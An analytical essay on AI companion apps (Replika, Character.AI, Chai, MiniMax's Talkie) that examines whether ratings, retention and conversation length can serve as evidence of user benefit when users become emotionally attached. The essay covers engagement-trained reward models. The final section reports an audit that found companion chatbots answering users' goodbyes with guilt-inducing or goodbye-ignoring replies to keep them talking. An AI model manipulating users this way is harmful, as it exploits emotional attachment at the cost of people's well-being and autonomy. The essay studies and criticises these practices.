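# Emotional attachment to AI companions and the reliability of user satisfaction data

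## Companion apps and user satisfaction as evidence of a good product

An AI companion app is a chatbot that a company sells for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or role-play. Replika, Character.AI and Chai are among the best known. As with most consumer software, the makers can judge success by how users rate the app, how long they talk, how often they come back and whether they pay. These are satisfaction signals, meaning anything a company records and interprets as approval. For most products, such signals are decent evidence of quality. Companion apps may be an exception, because a user can grow attached to the chatbot itself.

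A hypothetical user, Ruth, gives her companion app five stars, talks to it every evening and has renewed her subscription twice. Before she installed it she saw friends most weeks, and now she sees them every couple of months. Her rating, daily sessions and payments make her look like an excellent customer, but the company has no data on her friendships. Her friends may have moved away, and her evenings with the chatbot may be the best part of a bad year. Or she may have begun turning down invitations because the chatbot was easier company. The company's records would look the same in both cases, although the app has helped her in the first and probably harmed her in the second.

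### What the apps are and how they earn money

*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) defines AI companions as generative AI chatbots that hold personal, two-way conversations, that users customise into partner-like avatars, and that companies market for friendship, emotional support and romance. Marketing is an important part of that definition because a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can hold much the same conversation, but its maker sells it for tasks.

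Replika and Character.AI also differ in their features. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Replika users name their companion, design its avatar, choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner, and talk to it in voice calls, while the app stores a memory of earlier conversations. Character.AI users create and talk to various personas, which *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes as fictional characters, public figures or the users' own inventions.

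People do not always use chatbots as they are marketed. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and around a tenth of Replika users went to it for practical help. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that the companies behind the general assistants say companion-like use is rare. Findings about ChatGPT can therefore bear on companion apps, but only indirectly, because most ChatGPT users did not go looking for a relationship and OpenAI does not depend on selling them one.

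Few companion companies publish accounts. An exception is MiniMax, a Shanghai company that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and runs an app called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. MiniMax calls it an entertainment platform, not a companion app, though users spend their time there with what the company describes as "emotionally responsive" virtual characters. Its prospectus breaks the app's revenue down by source (the 2024 figures are unaudited):

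| Talkie/Xingye revenue, US$ million | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 9.90 | 11.19 |
| Subscriptions | 2.92 | 6.60 |
| In-app top-ups | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Total | 13.53 | 18.75 |

These revenue sources depend on somewhat different user behaviour. MiniMax earns money when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, so time in the app can bring in revenue even from users who never pay. Subscribers pay a non-refundable fee upfront for premium functions. Users can also top up their accounts with credits to spend on virtual items.

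The app averaged 20.05 million monthly users in those nine months of 2025 and took in less than a dollar for each. But 1.39 million users paid at least once, and they brought in about 40% of the revenue, or about $5.40 each. Paying users are a small group compared with the monthly audience, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because payers accumulate over nine months. Subscriptions more than doubled in a year, while advertising grew by 13%. This shift gives the company good reason to care about the users who like the product most.

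In its prospectus, MiniMax also credits the growth in monthly users partly to the "positive ratings" of Talkie/Xingye, and describes feedback from users of its consumer products as valuable for improving them quickly. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company reports $53.1 million in revenue from all its consumer products, up 143% in a year, and names "higher user engagement" and a greater willingness to pay among the main causes. That total includes a video generator, so it doesn't measure Talkie's revenue alone. The company cut its selling costs from $87.0 million to $51.9 million in the same year, which it attributes to organic growth and user referrals.

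### How many people use them

Estimates of companion app use depend heavily on what the pollster counts. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of US adults have ever used one, based on a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people. Only 8% called themselves frequent users.

In the same month, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about purposes instead of products. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet had turned to a chatbot for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. The list of purposes was broad, and 66% of this group had used a chatbot to amuse themselves, while 20% had used one when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. In the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. So roughly 2% of internet-using adults had used one of the best-known companion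 apps, far below Verasight's 35% for the whole category. Verasight asked about use at any time, not just in the past six months, and there are many other apps, but it seems likely that a good share of its respondents were thinking of ChatGPT too.

British figures point the same way. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Kirk and colleagues report that 5% used an AI designed for companionship, against 68% who used a general-purpose one. (The 68% only makes sense as a share of the third who had sought such contact; the 5% is presumably a share of the same group.)

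Teenagers report much more use. According to The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025), nearly three in four American teenagers had used AI companions by mid-2025, and more than half were regular users. However, this pollster also counted general assistants when teenagers used them for personal conversation.

Company totals also need care because they can include everyone who ever signed up. Manoli and colleagues report that Replika had passed 30 million users by August 2024, up from 2 million in early 2018. Chai and Character.AI have each reached 10 million downloads on Google's app store. MiniMax reported 147 million users to date for Talkie/Xingye at the end of September 2025, about seven times the 20 million who used it in an average month.

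Even the larger figure is small compared with the number of people who use general assistants. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026), and Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows how common chatbots have become. Still, companion apps have tens of millions of users.

### Loneliness, attachment and emotional dependence

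Many people use AI companions without becoming attached to them. Axios cites a US and UK survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. The different things a heavy user might be feeling are easy to confuse, and confusing them quickly leads to mistakes in the argument about satisfaction data.

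Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. A person can be lonely before ever using a chatbot, and can then use one without becoming attached to it. For example, a widower who misses his wife might try Replika for two evenings, find it silly and delete it.

Attachment here means a felt bond with the chatbot, which shows when the user seeks it out for comfort and is distressed at separation. The idea comes from the psychology of human bonds. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that people form attachments to a partner they perceive as safe and reliable. One sign psychologists look for is proximity maintenance, or keeping the other close. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives the example of Replika users who keep the app open while they work or build it into their bedtime routine. *Alignment Is Not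 Enough* (2026) lists two more signs, a "safe haven" that comforts a person in distress and a "secure base" that encourages them to go out and explore. Kirk and colleagues use separation distress as their core measure, with users' sadness when conversations end as a proxy. Whether a bond with software meets the psychological definition is disputed.

A user can be attached to an AI companion without being in any trouble. For example, a nurse might talk to her companion before bed and grieve if the company shut it down, but still have a full life, with a sister she calls every day and a choir on Thursdays.

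Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that is hard to stop or that crowds out other parts of life. For example, a student is dependent if he has deleted and reinstalled the app three times and now skips dinner with his flatmates to talk to it. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* describes a similar pattern, in which users put the chatbot ahead of their real-life relationships.

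Real cases are harder to classify. One respondent to the Elon survey, whose health conditions keep them isolated, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." But if illness had already ended their social life, the chatbot may not have displaced any human contact, and we don't know whether they could stop using it. The hypothetical Ruth is just as hard to classify, because five stars and a session every evening could describe a lonely woman with a pleasant hobby, one who is attached but doing fine, or one who is dependent and doing badly.

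### Why satisfaction normally counts

The usual reason for trusting users is that they know things about their own lives that others don't. Ruth knows what her evenings were like before the app, what her friends are like and how she feels in the morning. A product manager knows almost none of this, and a psychologist with a questionnaire knows only a little. Sara Megan Kay, who discovered Replika in 2021 and later launched "My Husband, the Replika", told Axios that most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." Anyone who wants to overrule her should explain what they know about her life that she doesn't.

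Competition adds to this, because customers can leave an app in a few seconds. If a chatbot is dull or cruel, its ratings fall and its subscribers cancel. If the company also uses approval to train its models and to choose between versions of the product, versions that upset or mislead people score badly. The company drops those and keeps the ones that people were glad to have talked to. Approval then selects for well-behaved AI without anyone at the company having to define good behaviour in advance. This reasoning is roughly right for a great many products.

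User satisfaction is very good evidence of a navigation app's quality. If the app sends a driver down a closed road, she finds out within minutes, she is the one delayed, and only habit keeps her from switching. Satisfaction with a companion app is harder to interpret because a change in someone's friendships can take months to show and has many other possible causes. The user may also feel about leaving the app roughly as she would about dropping a friend.

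### The argument that companion apps are an exception

The case against trusting satisfaction data from these apps has four premises:

1. Attachment raises the signals. A user who feels a bond with the chatbot rates it higher, talks longer, returns more often or pays more readily than the same user would without the bond.
2. The raised signals do not track benefit, where benefit means how much better or worse off the user is because of the app, whatever the user says or does about it.
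3. The users most affected are the least able to notice that anything is wrong.
4. These users supply much of the data.

If a company trains models or makes business decisions on user satisfaction data, it will favour whatever deepens attachment, even if no one intends this. For example, an engineer might compare two versions of a chatbot and find that the one that tells users it missed them gets longer conversations and better ratings, so the company ships it. Kirk and colleagues raise a related worry that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people use them over long periods.

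If attachment raises Ruth's signals without making her better off, they are misleading evidence that the product benefits her. If she also cannot tell that she is no better off, she will not complain or leave, which is how the problem would usually be corrected. How misleading the company's totals are depends on how much of the data comes from people like her.

Each premise can also be false while the others are true. Attached users might be harsher raters than casual ones, since someone who loves a particular character has the most reason to leave one star when an update changes it. Or attachment might raise the signals and be worth it, in which case Ruth's five stars are accurate. A defender of companion apps should probably focus on this possibility, because if attachment does people as much good as the signals suggest, then data that favour attachment favour something good. Heavily affected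 users might also notice what is happening to them and say so in reviews or quit. The signals would then fall without outside intervention, though perhaps late.

The last premise depends partly on whether a company counts messages or users. Suppose ten of every hundred users are strongly attached, and each sends ten times as many messages as any of the other ninety. Those ten send 100 of every 190 messages, so a company that trains on messages learns mostly from them. Weighting each user equally would reduce their share to a tenth.

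## How companion apps turn user behaviour into a satisfaction score

Companion apps collect explicit signals, where users choose to give an opinion, and implicit signals, where the company infers an opinion from what users do. In both cases, someone at the company has to decide what the behaviour means, which involves making an assumption about the user.

### What each signal assumes

Star ratings seem to be the most direct measure of satisfaction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, asked users to rate 5% of the chatbot's replies from one to four stars. Users gave 84.3% of the rated replies four stars and only 1.6% one star. A company that averages such ratings assumes that users are judging the reply and not the character they are fond of, and that users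 who rate replies resemble those who ignore the request. Because so many ratings are at the maximum, they also do little to distinguish a good reply from a very good one.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes take little effort, and users can give them without waiting for a prompt. Replika users can upvote or downvote a message, or hold the button to label it as love, funny, offensive or meaningless. Each vote is assumed to be about that message, but a user who gives a thumbs-up when her companion says good night may be approving of the whole evening.

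Many apps also have a button that regenerates the chatbot's reply. Irvine and colleagues treat every regenerated reply as a failure, but MiniMax reports that people on Talkie and Xingye mostly regenerate replies at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love, because they want their own "perfect moment". If both are right about their users, the same click signals annoyance on one app and emotional investment on the other.

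People may keep talking to a companion app because they are enjoying themselves, but also because they are upset or can't sleep, so a long conversation doesn't necessarily mean a satisfied user. Longer conversations also don't always go with more return visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined use of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and found that the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, while the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. This correlation doesn't show that long conversations put people off, but it makes it harder to treat length and return visits as two measures of the same satisfaction.

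Day-30 retention is the share of new users who use the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the overall measure that companies often try to improve. Treating it as a satisfaction score means assuming that the app is serving the people who come back and failing the people who don't. A man who installs a companion app after his divorce, relies on it for three weeks and stops using it once he starts seeing friends again counts as a failure. A user who is still active on day 30 counts as a success whether or not the app is helping her.

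Payment is harder to dismiss as evidence of satisfaction, because the user gives something up. But a subscriber may be paying to keep a conversation from stopping rather than for a better product. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day in 2022, and Irvine and colleagues found a spike of conversations that ended at exactly that length. An automatic renewal is weaker evidence than a first purchase.

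Store reviews are a reliable measure of satisfaction only if the people who write them are representative of all users. Reviewers probably have stronger feelings than the average user, positive or negative, and may be reacting to a price rise or a recent update. Reviews also serve as advertising, so a company has reason to want good ones whether or not they reflect user satisfaction.

The closest thing to a question about benefit is a prompt that Replika shows during conversations: "How does this conversation make you feel?" The user can answer better, the same or worse. The answers describe the user rather than the reply, but they measure mood in the middle of a conversation, which can improve even when an activity is harmful, as it often does when a smoker has a cigarette.

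### Reward models and best-of-N selection

All these signals arrive after the user has seen the reply. To predict beforehand which reply will do well, a company can train a reward model, which takes the conversation so far and a possible next reply and scores how likely people are to approve of it. Chai's paper describes the most fully documented case of a companion company training a reward model on its users' behaviour, although the case is now historical.

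Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. The company then trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, as the reward model. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, the reward model scored them all, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N selection (N is the number of candidates), does not train the chatbot on the scores.

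Chai normally used four candidate replies. Going from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but more candidates cost more to generate and can slow the app down. Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

The reward model needed examples of good and bad replies, and paying people to label millions of them would have been expensive, so Irvine and colleagues computed what they call pseudo-labels from users' behaviour. One of these counts a reply as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it.

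Suppose a chatbot sends ten replies before the user stops, and K is 3. After reply 7 the user sends three more messages, so reply 7 counts as engaging, as do all the replies before it. Only two user messages follow reply 8, one follows reply 9 and none follows reply 10. Replies 1 to 7 are therefore good examples and replies 8 to 10 are bad ones. (The index ranges printed in the paper put reply 8 in both groups, but its description in words settles the matter.)

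If reply 10 was "It's late, and your sister is still waiting for you to call her back", and the user stopped chatting and called her, the reply still gets the label "bad". Gibberish would get the same label if the user stopped there, because the label records that the user stopped but not why.

People who talk for a long time supply more of Chai's training data, and a larger share of their data consists of good examples. The dataset has a separate row for each reply, so when K is 3, a conversation with 200 replies supplies 200 rows, of which 197 are good examples. A conversation with five replies supplies five rows, of which two are good examples. The paper doesn't describe any correction for this imbalance.

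### What Chai's experiments found

Chai tested its reward models on randomly chosen groups of users, with a comparison group whose chatbot had no reward model. Its main measure was mean conversation length:

MCL = total number of user messages ÷ number of conversations

Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, which reached roughly 50% with 24 million rows. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 70%, but the largest in the body of the paper is 54%. That figure includes the effect of switching to a different version of the chatbot, which lengthened conversations by 16% on its own.

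For retention, the company followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. A 30% rise could mean going from 10% of users to 13%, and the paper doesn't give the starting level.

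The model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. The model trained on regenerated replies had twice that effect, although it barely lengthened conversations, and the reported margins of about 4.5 points are too small to explain the difference. The abstract is therefore misleading when it presents longer conversations as leading to higher retention. The 30% gain in retention came with conversations that were 17% longer, not 70%.

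Training on star ratings worked less well. A reward model that predicted four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. A model that predicted replies with three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%. This might mean that what users rate highly differs from what keeps them talking. Another explanation is that 84% of ratings are four stars, so a four-star rating carries very little information.

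Irvine and colleagues also had to account for their heaviest users' very long conversations, a few of which can skew an average. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers therefore redefined mean conversation length to include only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is a sensible statistical fix, but it excludes the conversations most likely to involve a very attached user from the main measure of success. The researchers don't mention a similar limit on the training data.

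The experiments measured conversation length, regenerated replies, star ratings and retention, but none measured well-being. Irvine and colleagues argue that a user who enjoys the experience will want to continue it. This is plausible, but they never asked whether the users who continued were enjoying it or better off for it. Chai Research makes a similar assumption on its blog, where it lists user experience, engagement and retention together as things that better models improve.

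The experiments are still fairly convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that a company can keep people using a companion app simply by choosing replies with a small model trained on their behaviour. They randomly assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000. The details are less reliable because the paper is an unfinished draft, with some results still written as "X%", and it doesn't cover what Chai does today.

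### XiaoIce and conversation turns per session

Microsoft measured a companion by how long people talked to it before Chai did. It launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion meant to form long-term emotional connections with users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes conversation-turns per session as the measure of success for such chatbots. XiaoIce's average rose from 5 turns in its first version to 23 by 2016 and stayed there. Conversations between humans averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's own study.

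The XiaoIce team knew that conversation-turns per session (CPS) could be misleading, because a chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly saying that it doesn't understand. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged CPS over one to six months, reasoning that people don't return to a tedious chatbot. They also added practical skills, such as checking the weather, that shortened conversations but gave people a reason to come back. Averaging over months guards well against tricks that prolong conversations, but not against emotional dependence, because a dependent user will still have long conversations in the sixth month.

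The longest recorded conversation with XiaoIce in China ran for 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) cites long sessions like this one, along with high conversation-turns per session (CPS), as evidence of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues report the same conversation later that year, and explain that XiaoIce now ends sessions after 30 minutes so that users take a break for their health. They worry that users might become addicted, and ask whether a user should stay in control if she is isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce. It's hard to see how they could have detected either problem from CPS, since such a user would raise it.

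### What more recent accounts document

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta, which lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, though it isn't a companion company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind these characters. The stated goal is to improve the breadth of engagement (roughly, how regularly people use the characters) and its depth (how much they use them).

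Meta trained models to predict how users would react, including whether they would reply within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or send a "love" emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions well from the type of conversation alone, whatever the quality of the reply.

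Meta instead took its main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. It trained a reward model to score the chosen reply higher than the rejected one, then used these scores to train the chatbot itself, whereas Chai only filtered its chatbot's replies. As a secondary signal, Meta used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation to help rank the candidate replies from which the chatbot learned.

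Annotators have no history with the character, so using them probably removes one source of error. But they were still judging which reply was more engaging, and Meta still judged each new version by its users' behaviour in a seven-day randomised test. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, where depth fell by 2.9% even though the reward model strongly favoured the new replies. Meta responded by limiting how far it would push the reward score. That helps keep the score predictive of engagement, but doesn't address whether engagement tracks benefit to users. The paper describes the product as centred partly on well-being, but doesn't report a measure of it.

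Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, take a more direct approach and train a reward model on users' reactions in production. They argue that expert annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities, which is a fair objection to the annotator method. They also note that user feedback is sparse and sometimes adversarial. Their method is for language models in consumer products generally, not just companion characters.

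Among the companion companies, MiniMax comes closest to confirming that Chai's general approach is still in use. It trains its role-play model, M2-her, on signals that include how users regenerate replies and how long they stay engaged, after filtering out what it considers noise. It says that session length predicts satisfaction well and the number of turns less well, but doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction. It also tests its models in simulated conversations, where the faults it looks for include replies without a "hook" that invites the user to respond.

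MiniMax reports that long-term users develop deep emotional habits with particular characters. When the company swapped in a model it considered better, these users often felt that the change in style violated the character's voice. Attached users can therefore lower the signals for a new version, even one that might be good for them.

Replika says in an undated blog post that it uses upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune its language model, and acknowledges that this can favour likability over accuracy. It also says in the post that it monitors users' answers when they are asked how a conversation makes them feel, and on its help page that this feedback helps to train the AI. It doesn't say in either place how much weight these answers get compared with the votes.

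The evidence on Character.AI is thin. *Character.AI*, an unofficial set of second-hand technical notes, lists star ratings and message edits as the signals the company learns from. Nie and colleagues call both Character.AI's and Replika's methods opaque.

Direct documentation shows that Chai, Replika and MiniMax have trained models on their users' feedback or behaviour. It is reasonable to infer from the commercial incentives that companion companies in general do the same. There is much less evidence on how much weight they give each user. Meta, for example, limits any one character to 3% of the conversations in its training sample, but doesn't list a limit per user among its main constraints. None of these accounts describes training a model on payments or store reviews, so those signals may matter more for business decisions than for training.

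### Rating error and weighting error

A satisfaction score can overstate the benefit users get in two ways. Users may signal more satisfaction than their benefit warrants (rating error), or satisfied users may supply more than their share of the data (weighting error). These errors need different remedies, so it helps to separate them mathematically.

For each user, s is the average satisfaction they signal, b is the benefit they get, and w is the number of ratings they supply. A "rating" can be any recorded item, including a row in a dataset like Chai's. We assume that s and b share a scale from 0 to 1. No such scale exists in practice, but the assumption makes the structure of the problem clear.

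The company's recorded average adds up all the ratings and divides by how many there are. If E means the average over users, counting each user once, then:

recorded average = E[ws] / E[w]

The covariance of w and s, written Cov(w, s), is E[ws] − E[w]E[s]. It's positive when the users who supply more ratings also tend to give higher ones. Substituting it into the recorded average and subtracting average benefit, E[b], gives:

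recorded average − average benefit = E[s − b] + Cov(w, s) / E[w]

The first term on the right is the rating error and the second is the weighting error.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 users:

| | Users | Ratings each (w) | Satisfaction (s) | Benefit (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attached | 100 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

The 900 casual users supply 900 ratings averaging 0.6, and the 100 attached users supply 2,000 ratings averaging 0.95, so a tenth of the users account for 69% of the data. The average recorded rating is (900 × 0.6 + 2,000 × 0.95) / 2,900, or 0.841. The average benefit is 0.6 for casual users but only 0.3 for attached users, which gives an average across all users of (900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3) / 1,000, or 0.57. The company's score therefore overstates the average benefit by 0.271.

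If the company counted each user once, average satisfaction would be 0.635. This would remove the weighting error, which accounts for 0.206 of the gap between average satisfaction and average benefit. Satisfaction would still exceed benefit by 0.065 because of the rating error.

In this example, a simple change to the arithmetic removes about three-quarters of the problem. A company could make that change immediately because its records include the number of ratings each user supplied. It can't correct the rating error the same way because its records don't contain b. That error averages only 0.065 across all users because the 900 accurate ratings from casual users dilute it, but each attached user signals 0.65 more than the benefit they get.

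These results depend on the invented numbers. If b were 0.95 for the attached users, the rating error would be zero and the weighting error would stay the same. If attached users gave lower ratings than casual ones, the weighting error would be negative.

Companies usually use satisfaction scores to compare two versions of a product, not to measure absolute satisfaction. If both versions have the same errors, the errors cancel out. The comparison is therefore reliable for many decisions, such as whether to fix a bug that makes the chatbot repeat itself, but not when the change affects attachment.

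Suppose a new version turns 50 of the casual users into attached ones, with the same numbers as the other attached users. The recorded average rises from 0.841 to 0.873, while average benefit falls from 0.57 to 0.555. The score that counts each user once also rises, from 0.635 to 0.653, so the company would ship the worse version whichever score it used.

### Users who left

Both calculations leave out people who stopped using the app before they rated anything. Suppose another 200 people tried the app in the example, each got a benefit of 0.2 and deleted it within a day. The recorded average stays at 0.841 because they supplied no ratings, but the average benefit across all 1,200 people falls to 0.508. Giving every user equal weight doesn't correct this, because the calculation still includes only people who left ratings.

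Meta's measure of depth has a version of this problem, because it averages only over people who used the characters during the test week. If one person spends ten minutes with a character and another spends fifty, the average is thirty minutes. If a new version then drives the first person away, the average rises to fifty. Meta's measure of breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both.

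People who leave still count in the retention rate, because they remain in the group the company started with. Someone who found the chatbot creepy lowers day-30 retention by the same amount as someone who felt it was taking over their evenings or someone who no longer needed it. To tell them apart, the company would have to contact people who have already deleted the app and ask how they are.

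## Whether attachment makes users stay longer and rate higher

Users who feel warmly towards a companion chatbot talk to it for longer and open it more often. The first premise is the stronger claim that the bond itself raises the signals, and the fourth is that attached users supply much of the data. For both premises, the evidence on how long people talk and how often they come back is much stronger than the evidence on ratings.

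### What goes with heavy use

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Most used Character.AI, Replika or Snapchat's My AI. Participants reported how often and for how long they used the chatbot, and answered standard questionnaires on loneliness, personality and social life. Another questionnaire, adapted from a scale for problematic internet use, measured something close to emotional dependence, including signs such as losing control over use and feeling low without access. The survey had no attachment scale, and the nearest measures are how much people liked the chatbot socially and how much empathy they felt for it.

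Users who liked the chatbot more socially tended to have longer sessions (a correlation of 0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship) and to use it more often (0.22). Empathy for the chatbot correlated at 0.30 with session length and 0.32 with frequency of use. Problematic use correlated at 0.34 with frequency and, for session length, at 0.30 in the text but 0.25 in the appendix. These relationships are real but modest, since at a correlation of 0.3 one measure accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.

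Loneliness was much less closely related to use. Its correlation with session length was 0.10, and its correlation with frequency, 0.05, could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues' statistical model explained about half of the variation in loneliness. The strongest predictors were neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad) and having few friends and relatives to rely on. Problematic use and low agreeableness also predicted loneliness, but session length on its own did not. Long sessions might still be linked to loneliness through problematic use, although the estimated effect is tiny. Session length is therefore a poor indicator of loneliness among these users.

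An extended version of the paper, *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), describes seven types of user, which an algorithm produced by grouping people with similar answers:

| Type | Share of sample | Session length | Loneliness | Among the two highest for problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Adjusted Moderate | 23.0% | 0.67 | −1.22 | No |
| Fulfilled Dependent | 18.3% | 1.76 | −0.56 | Yes |
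| Lonely Light | 14.6% | 0.36 | 0.89 | No |
| Lonely Moderate | 13.6% | −0.35 | 1.03 | Yes |
| AI-Wary Light | 11.9% | −0.45 | −1.07 | No |
| Socially Challenged Frequent | 10.9% | −0.90 | 1.08 | No |
| Disengaged Light | 7.7% | −1.09 | −0.16 | No |

The scores for session length and loneliness appear to compare the seven group averages with one another, because each column sums to roughly zero. The Fulfilled Dependent group's session length score of 1.76 therefore means that it had by far the longest average sessions of the seven, not that its typical member was an extreme case.

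Users in the group the researchers labeled "fulfilled" had long sessions and high problematic use, but they were less lonely than average and had an ordinary amount of contact with other people. They reported that the chatbot had made talking to people easier and more enjoyable, but also that they had become less interested in doing so. The researchers didn't ask participants how satisfied they were with the app, so we don't know whether these users would give it five stars, though it's easy to imagine that they would.

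The Lonely Moderate group scored about as high on problematic use, but its members were lonely and saw little of other people. Their sessions were slightly shorter than average. Using session length to identify dependent users would therefore pick out those who seem to be coping and miss those who seem to be struggling.

I wouldn't lean on the boundaries between these types, however.

The grouping scored −0.04 on the usual measure of how well groups separate people, which runs from −1 to 1, so the average person fitted a neighbouring group about as well as their own. The appendix also lists identical percentages for what the two high-dependence groups talk about and why they started, which is probably a copying error.

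### How concentrated emotional use is

The best data on concentration come from ChatGPT, a general assistant. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed people who used its voice mode in late 2024. They compared randomly chosen voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Language models checked over 3 million conversations for signs such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, and no person read them.

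Heavy users showed every sign more often than the random sample did, but they differed more from one another than from that sample. Of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority showed most of the signs in under 1% of their conversations or never. The top tenth for a given sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for affection may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

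Heavy use and attachment overlap among ChatGPT users, but they are different things. In a short survey by Phang and colleagues that received 4,076 answers, few people called ChatGPT a friend, whether or not they were heavy users, and heavy users were only slightly more likely to do so. Those who did showed more of the emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the automated checks were detecting real attachment.

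These figures describe how emotional use is distributed, but the fourth premise is about how much of the data comes from attached users. Irvine and colleagues' figures for Chai, a companion app, allow a rough calculation. Of every 1,000 conversations on the day they describe, 500 had ten messages or fewer, which makes at most 5,000 messages in total. One conversation had more than 5,000 messages, and another eleven had more than 500 each. The longest twelve conversations therefore contained over 10,500 messages, more than twice as many as the shortest 500. We don't know whether the people in those twelve were attached, though sending 5,000 messages to a chatbot suggests some attachment.

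Most people who try an AI companion probably never become strongly attached to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is decent evidence against the idea that companions are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and the average could hide a few who became very attached.

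*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) also reports that companion apps lose many of their users over time, even though their sessions are as long as those of gaming platforms. If casual users leave and attached ones stay, the attached users' share of the data grows each month, even if nobody becomes more attached. The fourth premise is likely to hold for data that count messages or sessions, although no study here measures that share directly.

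### What happens when a user says goodbye

A companion's own behaviour can keep users in a conversation. People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, as they would to a friend, and the chatbot can use its reply to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

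The researchers tested those replies on six apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user for four exchanges and then send a farewell, 200 times on each app. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye. The share they judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They judged none of the replies manipulative on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product that sold no premium extras at the time.

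The audit can't establish that companies train their chatbots to discourage users from leaving. A chatbot playing a character in a romance may do this because characters in romances do. Chai also doesn't fit that explanation well. It had selected its replies for conversation length a few years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of this behavior among the five commercial apps.

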